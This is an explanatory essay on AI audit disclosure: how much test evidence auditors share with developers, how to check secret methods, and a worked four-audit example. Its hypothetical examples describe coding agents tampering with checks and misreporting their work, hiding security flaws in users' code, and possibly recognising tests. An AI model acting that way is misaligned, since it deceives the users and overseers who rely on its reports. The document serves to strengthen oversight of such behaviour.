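Auditors should show developers evidence even when they don't trust them, because auditors make mistakes and the people who built a system are often best placed to notice them. A finding may also stop a release or lose the company a contract, so the company should have a proper chance to reply, which gives outsiders more reason to believe the finding. The auditor owes the developer more evidence when a finding could do it more harm. For a private recommendation, a description of the failure is often enough. If the finding can stop a release, the developer should see the evidence for every fact it seriously disputes.

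The developer is entitled to answer the present finding, and to do that it may need to see the 15 failed jobs, or at least a fair sample of them. It has no comparable claim to information that would help it prepare for the next audit, such as the items the auditor hasn't used or the threshold the auditor will set next year.

Brundage and colleagues add that letting a developer correct factual errors shouldn't give it undue influence over the conclusions. The auditor could prevent that by taking corrections in writing, by a fixed date, and deciding itself which to accept. It would publish any change it made at the developer's request, with the reason.

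The developer will mostly look for errors that count against it, just as Barr expected banks to do with the Federal Reserve's models. Suppose the developer shows that in three of the 15 failures, the user had asked the agent to change the check. The auditor should accept the correction, then review the 45 passes just as carefully. If the auditor finds two passes where the agent tampered with a check and nobody noticed, the corrected total is 14 failures instead of 12.

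Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives. Directors need the conclusions, the reasoning and the uncertainty, but seldom the test items. The auditor can put those items in a separate file with its own access list, so that anyone who forwards the report doesn't also share them.

If an auditor can't show the developer enough evidence to allow a proper reply, it can ask an independent reviewer to examine the evidence. Otherwise it should weaken the finding. For example, if the records have gaps, the auditor can fairly conclude, "We could not confirm that monitoring stayed on," and can defend that conclusion without revealing who told it to look there.

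### Repairing the examples or repairing the fault

A developer that sees three transcripts may train its agent until the agent handles those three jobs correctly. The agent could learn to be honest about failing checks, or it could learn something narrower, such as not to edit files with "test" in their names. Both lessons produce perfect behaviour on the three examples, so the training doesn't favour the general one.

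Some repairs remove only the visible sign of the fault. If the auditor noticed the tampering because the agent mentioned it in its written reasoning, further training may teach the agent to stop mentioning it. A retest should therefore cover what happened to the files as well as what the agent wrote.

A retest on the disclosed failures can show improvement even if the developer changed nothing, because models often behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of tampering in each of the 60 jobs. Chance then determined which 15 jobs it failed, and if the unchanged agent repeats those 15, it will tamper in only about four. The developer could report in good faith that it had fixed the other 11. The auditor should instead run both the old and new agents several times on each job and compare the results.

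The auditor also needs *unseen variants*, which are test items the developer hasn't seen that provoke the same fault. Close variants change the programming language, the file names or the wording. Distant variants present the same temptation in a different task. For instance, the agent might be preparing a financial summary whose totals don't add up, and be able to alter the source figures to fix them. The auditor should write both kinds before it discloses anything, because the examples it chooses to show may otherwise influence the variants.

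Suppose the old agent fails 25% of the time on all three sets. The new agent's failure rates might then have these explanations:

| Disclosed examples | Close variants | Distant variants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | The repair did nothing |
| 0% | 24% | 25% | The agent learned the examples |
| 0% | 3% | 24% | The agent learned to behave in this kind of coding job |
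| 0% | 2% | 3% | The repair worked, or the agent recognises the tests |

Distant variants matter because close ones may be too easy. In *LeakScale*, for example, memorised answers still helped after rewording.

If a repaired agent does well in every test, as in the bottom row, it may still have suspected it was being tested, and running more similar variants won't rule that out. The auditor should also check the agent's records from ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

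A good retest includes some jobs in which changing the check is correct, for example because the user says it is out of date. An agent that refuses these jobs too has learned to avoid changing checks altogether. Customers would soon complain, and the developer might then undo the repair.

The number of variants depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the old failure rate of 25% hasn't changed, the agent has about a 4% chance of passing 11 independent variants in a row (0.75^11), so 11 clean results are good evidence of some improvement. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 variants without a failure, and for 1% it needs 299. Detecting small differences also takes large samples. ISED gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 74 to 89. Another model that scores 87 may not be any better.

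Each retest gives an unrepaired model another chance to pass by luck. If its chance of passing one attempt is 10%, its chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts is 41%. The auditor should use new variants of the test each time, give the developer only the overall result, and publish the number of attempts.

The developer can make all this more informative by explaining what caused the fault. For example, its staff might find that training rewarded the agent whenever every check passed, even if the agent had rewritten one. Correcting that reward should make the agent more honest in other coding jobs too, and perhaps with the financial summary. Adding an instruction never to edit checks would probably not fix the financial problem. The auditor can ask the developer to predict the results before the retest. A correct prediction about variants the developer has never seen is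 better evidence of a real repair than a passing score.

### When the danger can't wait

Sometimes the auditor should give the developer the full evidence at once. Suppose an auditor finds a sequence of ordinary requests that makes a publicly available model give working instructions for a biological weapon. Someone else could find the same sequence that afternoon, so the auditor should send the exact requests, the model's answers and the settings without first waiting for the developer's own account.

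The decision rule gives the same answer. In the earlier example, disclosing a method added 12 units of expected harm over four later audits. If the weakness has a 2% chance each day of leading to an incident that does 1,000 units of harm, each day of delay adds 20 units of expected harm. The auditor should therefore disclose everything relevant if that helps the developer stop the danger even a day sooner.

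To fix this weakness, the developer needs everything the auditor has on it, but not the auditor's other biological test items or the name of the employee who suggested looking for it. If a description of the problem would let the developer switch off the affected feature within the hour, the auditor can send the description first and the transcripts once the feature is off.

The argument for showing the developer the full evidence is weaker if the developer is creating the danger deliberately. A manager who has ordered staff to run agents without monitoring already knows about the problem, and would mainly learn from the evidence which records to delete. The auditor should first secure copies of the logs, then take the matter to the board or a regulator.

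An auditor under this kind of pressure has little time to argue about its contract, so before the audit starts, both sides should name a person the auditor can reach at any hour, agree on what counts as an emergency, and list who may read the material. Once it has shown the material, the auditor should assume that the method is compromised and start replacing it. The United States seems not to have done this after Wisner showed India the photograph.

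## Checking an auditor whose methods are secret

When an auditor keeps a method secret, the developer and the public can't tell whether the method works. The method may raise too many false alarms. The auditor may apply it more strictly to one company than to another, or let someone else use its access for another purpose, such as spying. Cofone and Strandburg's warning applies here too, because an auditor with a weak test has its own reasons to claim that disclosure would let developers game the test.

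Suppose 10 out of every 100 models hide a dangerous capability, and an auditor's secret test catches 60% of them. If the test also flags 5% of the other 90 models, about 43% of its findings are false alarms. If it flags 15% of those 90, about 69% of its findings are false alarms. The developer receives the same accusation in both cases. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that people currently judge evaluators mostly by their past work and reputation, but these are a poor guide to a false alarm rate that nobody has measured.

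UNSCOM, the first UN inspection commission in Iraq, lost much of its reputation because of its secret dealings with governments, even though nobody had shown that those dealings made its findings wrong.

### What governments lent the inspectors

UNSCOM began without a regular budget. According to UNMOVIC, national governments paid almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors. Governments also lent it helicopters and vehicles, and supplied satellite pictures along with their own interpretations. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours, free of charge.

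UNSCOM needed outside intelligence because Iraq was hiding so much. Rolf Ekeus, its first head, explained in Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* how he obtained it. UNSCOM set up a unit that could receive, protect and analyse secret material. As governments came to trust the unit, the flow of intelligence grew from "a mere trickle to a broad stream". By 1997 Ekeus thought UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons programmes than any single government did. But it still had very few people who could interpret photographs, so it often had to rely on outsiders to do it.

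Western companies that had sold equipment to Iraq would talk to UNSCOM only if it promised not to expose them. Ekeus compared himself to a journalist protecting sources, and admitted that the policy did little to deter other companies from making similar sales. UNSCOM was keeping some secrets so it could surprise Iraq and others to protect these companies, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which secrets served which purpose.

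### The scanners and the camera relays

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. The services that guarded Saddam also hid Iraq's weapons, so the inspectors had wanted to listen to their radios. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings.

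UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners but didn't get everything the scanners picked up. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave them the parts that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information gathered this way helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. American officials confirmed the eavesdropping, said UNSCOM had asked for it, and blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its weapons and its regime.

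An AI auditor could cause a similar leak without meaning to. If it uses one company's model to grade transcripts from another company's unreleased model, it sends those transcripts to a competitor.

Gellman (1999) reported on a separate operation in an article for the Washington Post. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman wrote that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi army communications. The United States didn't tell Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler. One official said it hadn't wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked.

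The evidence for the relay operation is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and on officials he didn't name. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but wouldn't discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and should have found any hidden antenna. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had reportedly noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2s flew over. The evidence establishes that the United States kept intelligence gathered with the scanners for its own use. The account of the relays is plausible but unconfirmed.

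Butler had said in January that "we have never conducted spying for anybody", in a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. He may have been sincere, but if Gellman's account is right, his word was no guarantee because he couldn't have known about the antennas.

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, couldn't check either. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), a statement of 6 January, said that he had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind". It added that UNSCOM could see classified American intelligence but he and his staff could not, and that the Security Council was responsible for overseeing UNSCOM. Within two days, American officials had confirmed the use of the scanners. The Council was also badly placed to investigate, because the United States was a permanent member.

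### What the commission lost

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and had once banned the Americans among them. After January 1999 other governments found this complaint harder to dismiss. RFE/RL reported that Russia wanted Butler replaced and that France wanted inspections that didn't rely on officials on loan from governments. Butler announced in February that he wouldn't seek another term.

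The reports of spying mainly made it harder to send the same commission back, because, as Inter Press Service wrote, they had "battered the inspectors' credibility". The inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, and the inspectors had left just before the December air strikes. Council members had also been criticizing Butler before the reports came out.

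The reports also did not prove UNSCOM wrong about Iraq's weapons. A UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel was therefore largely reviewing its own members' work, so its support counts for less than an outsider's would.

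An AI auditor could likewise be right about a model and still lose access, because no developer wants to let in someone who shares its secrets with others.

### How UNMOVIC reduced its dependence

Amorim's panel recommended employing inspectors through the UN wherever possible. It also recommended a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence providers, in a passage the Acronym Institute quotes. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, followed both recommendations.

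| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Drawback of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly on UN contracts, with inspectors from a list covering more than 50 countries | Fewer free experts |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Many bought commercially | UNMOVIC had to pay for them |
| Equipment | Mostly lent or donated | Mostly its own | UNMOVIC needed a larger budget |
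| Intelligence | Close cooperation with governments | Governments could send it to one office or the chairman, and got no intelligence back | Some governments may have sent less |

Loaned staff had caused trouble early on. Ekeus told Gellman that American team leaders on a 1991 inspection had reported directly to Washington, and that he had stopped them. But UNMOVIC recalls that in UNSCOM's first years many countries lent it their best experts, whom it could hardly have afforded to hire.

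UNMOVIC accepted that its one-way rule went against the usual expectation that people who share information get something back. It could still ask governments questions and tell them what information would be useful. Governments and companies also held material back because they feared leaks, so nobody knows how much intelligence UNMOVIC missed because of the rule.

The rule on intelligence wouldn't have prevented the relay operation, because hidden antennas can transmit information without an inspector's help. Buying its own equipment gave UNMOVIC better protection, as long as it also controlled who installed the equipment. But it still used surveillance aircraft that governments provided for free.

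An AI auditor should list everything it borrows, including staff, test sets, computing power and grading models, and what each lender receives in return. It can show the developer this list without revealing any test items. If a government supplies a secret test, the auditor should run it on a machine the government can't access and send the government only what the developer has agreed to share.

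### Giving an overseer access

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms. It would set standards for AI auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would approve its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, to keep any one country from controlling the nonprofit. UNSCOM's history supports this precaution, because one of the commission's overseers was also using it for its own purposes.

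Such a body may take years to create, since it needs new laws. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of auditors, including measures of how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

The overseer needs the right to see the secret methods, or it will be in Annan's position. It could pick several past findings at random and trace each back to the raw transcripts and scores. It could also compare the thresholds the auditor applied to different companies. But holding more secrets makes the overseer a more attractive target, as KPMG's theft of the PCAOB's inspection lists showed.

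An overseer can also test a secret method without seeing it. It prepares ten pairs of models and trains one model in each pair to hide a capability. The auditor isn't told which model that is and has to identify it in each pair. An auditor who only guessed would get nine or more right about 1% of the time.

Measuring false alarms takes more work. As in a retest, the overseer needs 59 clean results, but from harmless models, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Versions of one base model are cheaper to make than 59 different models, but they may all set off a false alarm for the same reason, or none may. A good result also doesn't rule out misuse. For example, UNSCOM's cameras could have passed any test of picture quality even with antennas hidden in the relay stations.

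### Second auditors and outside experts

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the overseer could check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. A second auditor who follows the same procedure may find a misread transcript or a wrong setting, but will probably get the same wrong answer if the procedure itself is flawed.

The second auditor can instead test the same claim with its own method, so neither has to show the other its method. If each method wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.25% of them. In practice the errors may be closely related, because auditors read the same papers and use the same public tools. If the two auditors disagree, someone still has to look at both methods to find out why.

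The reviewer could be an outside expert with no tie to the developer or the auditor. Such people are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. The same rules would suit reviewers, as would a ban on reviewing their own past work, which Amorim's panel would have broken.

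The expert could read the method at the auditor's office, ask for extra runs, and publish a signed opinion on whether the method supports the finding. If the developer still disputes the finding, the expert could arbitrate. The developer would have to trust the expert but could help choose who it is. Outside review of any kind was rare in the 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 that Staufer and colleagues examined. Only four reported whether anyone had done a peer review or quality check before publication.

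### Publishing the method later

An auditor can publish a method once it has stopped using it. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, and expecting that scrutiny gives the auditor a reason to be careful while the method is still secret. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. A private test may be just as flawed without anyone outside noticing.

If the auditor publishes a method only once it no longer needs it, a correction may come too late. If a false alarm delays a release by six months, the developer gains little from learning of the error two years later. The auditor may also keep postponing publication by claiming that it still needs the method. It should therefore set a publication date before the audit and let the overseer decide on any extension.

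Publishing in stages shortens the wait. An auditor that uses a fresh batch of questions for each audit could publish each batch after retiring it. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the questions after the first audit, although the auditor would have to keep writing new ones. The auditor should never publish instructions for making weapons, so an expert would have to check those items in private.

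### Committing to a plan without revealing it

Suppose a model's score jumps by 22 points after brief training, and the auditor reports a hidden capability because its threshold was 20. The developer suspects that the auditor lowered the threshold from 25 after seeing the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. Publishing that document would reveal the threshold and the targets. A *cryptographic commitment* lets the auditor publicly commit to the plan while keeping its contents secret.

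It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. The auditor proceeds as follows:

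1. It writes the plan, including the targets, test items, number of runs and thresholds.
2. It generates a long random value, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It puts *r* in front of the plan and computes the hash: *c* = SHA-256(*r*, plan).
4. It sends *c* to the developer and the overseer before the audit, so that both have a dated copy.
5. It carries out the audit.
6. Later, it reveals *r* and the plan to whoever is entitled to check them. They compute the hash again and compare it with *c*.

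Without the random value, the developer might be able to guess the plan. If the auditor uses a standard form and picks 4 areas out of 20, there are only 4,845 possible plans, and the developer could hash them all in well under a second to see which one matches. With a 256-bit random value, the developer would also have to guess one of about 10^77 possibilities.

If the hashes match, the auditor didn't alter the plan after sending *c*, because that would have required finding a different file with the same hash. The match doesn't prove that the plan was good, since a plan with a badly chosen threshold or a broken scoring program also produces a valid hash. It also doesn't prove that the auditor followed the plan. Someone has to check that against the audit's records.

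The auditor could also cheat by committing to ten plans with different thresholds and revealing only the one that suits the result. The overseer should therefore keep a numbered list of commitments and require the auditor to open every one. If the auditor changes its plan during the audit, as it sometimes should when it finds something unexpected, it can add a new dated commitment that explains why.

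The auditor can reveal its test items a few at a time. If it hashes each item separately, with a new random value for each, it can later show the developer three items and prove that they belonged to the original set while keeping the rest secret.

A similar technique can show that the auditor didn't single out certain areas unfairly. The auditor commits to a long random number, and the developer then sends one of its own. An agreed formula uses the two numbers to select four areas. The developer can't work out the selection without the auditor's number, and the auditor had to choose that number before seeing the developer's. When the auditor reveals its number after the audit, the developer can confirm that the auditor examined the areas the formula selected.

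None of this would have exposed the antennas in Iraq, because nobody would have put them in an inspection plan.

### What current guidance lets auditors withhold

ISED wants evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default. They should always state the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. If they withhold a dataset because it is dangerous, they should explain how they created and validated it. ISED lets evaluators decide what to withhold from each of the three audiences.

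The UK's AI Security Institute is less specific. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian argument for selective disclosure but doesn't set a rule for the institute's own confidential methods. Its older reports give some idea of its practice. Staufer and colleagues scored three from 2024, including joint work with its American counterpart, and gave all three zero for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The omission matters less for a government body than for a company that depends on its clients, but readers still need to know who took part and on what terms.

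Staufer and colleagues propose *audit cards* to supply this kind of information. A card lists who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also explains the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind their choices. Almost none of this reveals a test item, so an auditor with secret methods can fill in most of the card. But only 3 of the 20 reports they surveyed gave details of the auditors' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and only 7 specified the auditors' resources. The information on a card can still be false, and Staufer and colleagues do not settle who should see the confidential parts.

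Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with the full report and the same access to be able to reproduce the main steps of an audit, except for techniques "unique to the auditor". This exception protects an auditor that has spent a year building a new test, but it covers the methods that outsiders know least about. The paper doesn't define "unique", so an auditor could apply the word to an ordinary test with a few changes. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to be open with oversight bodies about their methods. The exception is reasonable if it keeps a technique only from rival auditors and oversight bodies can still examine it.

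| Guidance | What the auditor may withhold | Who can check what it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Dangerous data, ways around safeguards, test items at risk of contamination | Trusted bodies, if the evaluator shares it |
| UK AISI | No rule of its own in the 2026 post | Not stated |
| Audit cards | Confidential details, by redaction | Left open |
| Brundage and colleagues | Techniques unique to the auditor, from other auditors | The proposed oversight body |

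An auditor could combine the strongest parts of each. It would publish a card for every audit, explain how it validated any secret test, and give the overseer the full method. If no overseer exists yet, an outside expert could take its place.

### How many other auditors should know

Auditors who share their methods can find each other's mistakes and avoid building the same test twice. But each organisation that receives a method might leak it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so while the method is in use, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three organisations and 40% with ten.

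The benefit of each additional reviewer also shrinks. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw that would do 50 units of harm, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it. The first reviewer prevents 5 units of expected harm, the second 2.5, and the fifth only 0.3. If each reviewer also adds about half a unit of expected harm from possible leaks, the auditor should stop at four. These numbers are invented, but showing a method to a few careful reviewers will usually be worth the risk, while showing it to every auditor in the field usually won't.

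The auditor can reduce the risk of a leak by sharing only what each reviewer needs. A reviewer can judge a procedure from retired test items, or read the current ones on the auditor's computer without taking a copy. If reviewers need copies, the auditor can put a different invented detail in each one so it can trace a leak.

Auditors also need a reason to share their methods. A company that sells audits may not want to help its competitors, and an auditor that has lost a method because someone else was careless will be reluctant to share another. Governments sent UNSCOM far more intelligence once it had shown it could protect what it received. Auditors that want to exchange methods should therefore agree first on who may read them, where they will be stored and who pays to replace a method that leaks.

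## A disclosure plan worked through four audits

This section follows an invented example from contract to fourth audit. In late 2026 an auditor agrees to audit four successive models from one developer, one every six months from January 2027. The developer claims that its coding agent reports honestly on its own work.

The auditor has 1,200 test items. Each is a programming job that gives the agent a reason to hide something, such as a failing check, and the agent passes if its report matches what it did. The auditor also has a probe that reads recordings of the model's internal activity for signs that the agent is concealing a flaw in its code. An item takes half a day to write, but the probe took nine months to build and might be impossible to replace. The developer supplies recordings for every job and the auditor runs the probe on its own computer, so the developer knows only that the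 auditor examines internal activity.

### Dividing the items and setting the dates

Before the first audit, a program shuffles the items and divides them into four sets of 300, A, B, C and D. If the auditor chose the sets by hand, it might save its cleverest items for last, and a later difference in scores could mean only that some sets were harder. Each set counts as unseen in only one audit, because after that the developer's servers have processed its items.

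The auditor keeps variants of the same item in a single set, because disclosing an item from set A could otherwise reveal a close variant in set B. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, similarly limits its 500 secret test items to one from each group that shares a question. It draws 29 or 30 of them from each of 17 areas of law and keeps 672 other items in reserve to replace them if they leak.

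The auditor writes 60 spare items for adjusting its own prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that adjusting them on the items used for the final result is one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of testing. In this plan, if the auditor tuned its prompts on set A, the next model might do better on set A for that reason alone, and the auditor would mistake its own error for a leak.

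The contract includes a timetable of who receives what. The table gives the dates for the first audit, and later audits follow the same pattern.

| Recipient | Before the audit (December 2026) | With the draft finding (February 2027) | With the final report (March 2027) | After the next audit (September 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety staff at the developer | Criteria, possible targets, number of items | Scores, types of failure, ten newly written examples | All of set A, with transcripts and scoring | Comparison of sets A and B |
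| The developer's training staff | Criteria | Nothing | Types of failure | Set A, once public |
| The developer's board | Criteria and timetable | Serious findings only | Full report without test items | Comparison of sets A and B |
| Outside expert who checks the auditor | Sealed plan, and the right to see every method | Thresholds and probe results | Any records the expert asks for | Reasons for any delay in publishing |
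| Two other auditors | Criteria | Nothing | Procedure and false alarm rate | Set A and the scoring program |
| Public | Criteria and timetable | Nothing | Score on unseen items, its uncertainty, and a list of what the auditor withheld | Set A, except dangerous items |

An urgent danger overrides these dates. Otherwise, the sets move through the four audits as follows.

| Audit | Sets the auditor runs | Disclosed to safety staff afterwards | Retired and published | Still secret |
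|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A | A | None | B, C, D and the probe |
| July 2027 | A and B | B | A | C, D and the probe |
| January 2028 | B and C | C and, as it turns out, the probe | B | D |
| July 2028 | C and D | D | C | A replacement probe |

### The first audit

The agent passes 70% of set A. The auditor describes the types of failure, listens to the developer's objections, and discloses all 300 items with the final report. The developer could probably repair the fault with less information, but having the whole set lets it check every scoring decision. The auditor can disclose the whole set because it planned from the start to use a new one next time.

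It has to disclose the 210 passes as well as the 90 failures. If it disclosed only the failures, the disclosed items would be harder than average, and the comparison in the second audit would no longer be fair.

Other organisations disclose less, or disclose earlier. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes only examples that were never part of the scored test. MLCommons, an industry association, lets developers practise for its AILuminate safety test before the official run. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the online practice test uses a random selection of about half the official prompts. Developers get a close estimate of their result, but by the official run their systems have already received about half of the test. Because the selection is random, MLCommons could compare scores on the practised and unpractised prompts, much as the auditor does next.

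### The second audit and the leakage calculation

In July 2027 the new agent passes 90% of set A, which the safety staff have had since March, and 80% of set B, which nobody at the developer has seen. The auditor first checks whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/300 + 0.8 × 0.2/300) ≈ 0.029

or about 2.9 percentage points. Dividing the gap by this gives z = 10/2.9 ≈ 3.5. If disclosure had made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up less than once in a thousand such comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation treats the items as independent. If set A contains many families of similar items, the true standard error is larger.

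With only 50 items in each group, the same percentages would give a standard error of about 7.1 points and a z of about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the auditor should test more items before drawing a conclusion. The rules of *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, also call for more items instead of a verdict if the uncertainty range around the leading model's score includes the pass mark.

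The developer's repair seems to have produced a real improvement of about 10 points. The old agent passed 70% of set A, and since the sets were divided at random, it would probably have passed about 70% of set B too. The new agent passed 80% of set B. The auditor can check this estimate by running the old agent on set B, if the developer still has it.

The auditor publishes 80% as the result. Averaging the two sets would give 85%, which overstates how honest the agent is in situations it hasn't practised. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds new questions over time, likewise recommends rerunning a fixed group of questions and reporting the new group separately.

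### What the gap does and doesn't prove

NitiBench+ compares its released and secret items in the same way, and concludes that a model doing far better on the released ones has seen them. That conclusion is nearly right when the sets are divided at random, because general practice at honest reporting should help equally on both. A large gap therefore suggests that something specific to set A reached the agent, in training or through its standing instructions.

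The gap doesn't show how that happened. A manager may have ordered staff to train on the items, or someone may have used them by mistake. The auditor asks for the developer's account, inspects the log of who opened the files, and looks for its canary strings. It learns that an engineer had reworded 40 of the failed jobs as training examples, which the contract forbade. The auditor reports the breach without calling it deception, and the developer removes the examples before it trains the next model.

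Even if the auditor had found no gap, it couldn't have concluded that its method was intact. With 300 items in each set, it would miss a true gap of 5 points (85% against 80%) nearly two times in three. It would need about 900 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting one. Scores on both sets might also be too high because the agent recognises the tests or has learned their format. The International Network notes that training on a test's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores, and all four sets share the same format. The comparison also doesn't test whether the probe still works.

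Epoch AI's checks on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark show how hard these comparisons are to interpret when the groups are small. OpenAI has 28 of the problems in the hardest tier, with solutions, and Epoch holds out the other 20. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, with no evidence of overfitting. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. On the easier tiers, that model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

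Both models did much better on the 20 held-out problems, which may be easier than the other 28. If so, a leak could have raised the scores on those 28 without anyone noticing. Models tested on AusClinBench likewise scored on average 3.8 points lower on its 30 public items than on its 112 secret ones. AusClinBench rightly declines to treat this difference as a test for contamination. Dividing items at random won't always make small groups equally hard, but it lets the auditor calculate how large a difference to expect from luck.

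### Retiring set A

In September 2027 the auditor retires set A and publishes it, after making sure that it isn't using the same items to audit anyone else. By then the set is of little use for measuring this developer's models.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and secret tests can have many. When Epoch AI updated FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems, most of which had never been public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish individual items and the models' responses, but accepts that they may withhold some items or delay release for a fixed period. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe a face recognition test whose data NIST often kept secret even after the evaluation ended. They recommend publishing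 a test's design and the evidence that it works while keeping its questions private. That suits a test whose questions are expensive to replace, but the auditor in the example has already paid for the next set, so it has less reason to keep the current one private.

The auditor may also need to retire a set before its scheduled date. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons, including contamination, too many errors, and scores so high that they no longer distinguish between models. It also allows partial retirement, so when a reviewer finds that 12 items in set B have wrong scoring rules, the auditor removes only those items, labels the remaining 288 as version 1.1, and recalculates the earlier score so that later comparisons are fair. San Joaquin and colleagues want a retirement notice to explain how to read past results. They also want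 a way to appeal when someone other than the benchmark's makers retires it, and in an audit the outside expert can hear that appeal.

MLCommons (2026) plans to replace AILuminate's prompts based on how they perform instead of on fixed dates. It will look for prompts that no longer separate safer systems from less safe ones, or that nearly every system handles well. After each change, it will check that all 12 hazard categories still have enough prompts. This is a more precise way to choose which prompts to drop, but it requires results from many systems, and AILuminate has a large pool to draw on, with 24,000 prompts in its first version. An auditor with 300 items and one developer is better off with fixed dates and a rule for exceptions.

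The auditor starts writing set E in September 2027, even though sets C and D are still unused. Scale AI's annotators wrote about 1.75 arithmetic problems for every one they kept. At that rate, the auditor needs to write about 525 drafts to get 300 usable items, which would take over 260 days of work.

### The third audit and the decision to reveal the probe

In January 2028 the third agent passes 87% of set B and 85% of set C. The gap could easily be due to chance, and nothing in the transcripts looks wrong. But the probe flags 24 of the 300 jobs in set C, when it normally flags about 3 in 300 for harmless models. The auditor suspects the agent is leaving security flaws in users' code and not mentioning them. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks and says its own tests have found nothing.

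The auditor first looks for evidence it can show the developer without revealing the probe. It gives security engineers the code from the 24 flagged jobs and 24 others, without saying which are which. The engineers find a hidden flaw in five of the flagged jobs and in none of the others. The auditor shows the developer those five. The developer's staff agree the flaws are real but think they are ordinary mistakes. They can't reproduce the behaviour in their own tests.

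Next, the outside expert examines the probe and confirms its false alarm rate. That gives the developer good reason to take the finding seriously and delay the release, but its staff still don't know what to fix.

The auditor now estimates how much harm disclosure would prevent and how much it would cause. It thinks the finding is 80% likely to be right, and that the fault would do 100 units of harm if released. Sharing the probe would raise the developer's chance of a real repair from 30% to 70%, which prevents 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 units of expected harm. The auditor had hoped to use the probe in four more audits, each with a 10% chance of a similar fault. If disclosure cut the probe's detection rate from 60% to 20%, the loss would be 4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 units, even if no replacement ever worked, so the auditor should disclose the probe. If the probe would raise the chance of repair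 only from 30% to 45%, the gain would be 12 units, and the auditor should keep the probe secret and advise against the release.

The auditor gives the probe to four named members of the safety staff. They may use it to find where the behaviour comes from, but not to train the model or choose between its versions. They trace the behaviour to a training exercise that rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, and the developer removes the exercise.

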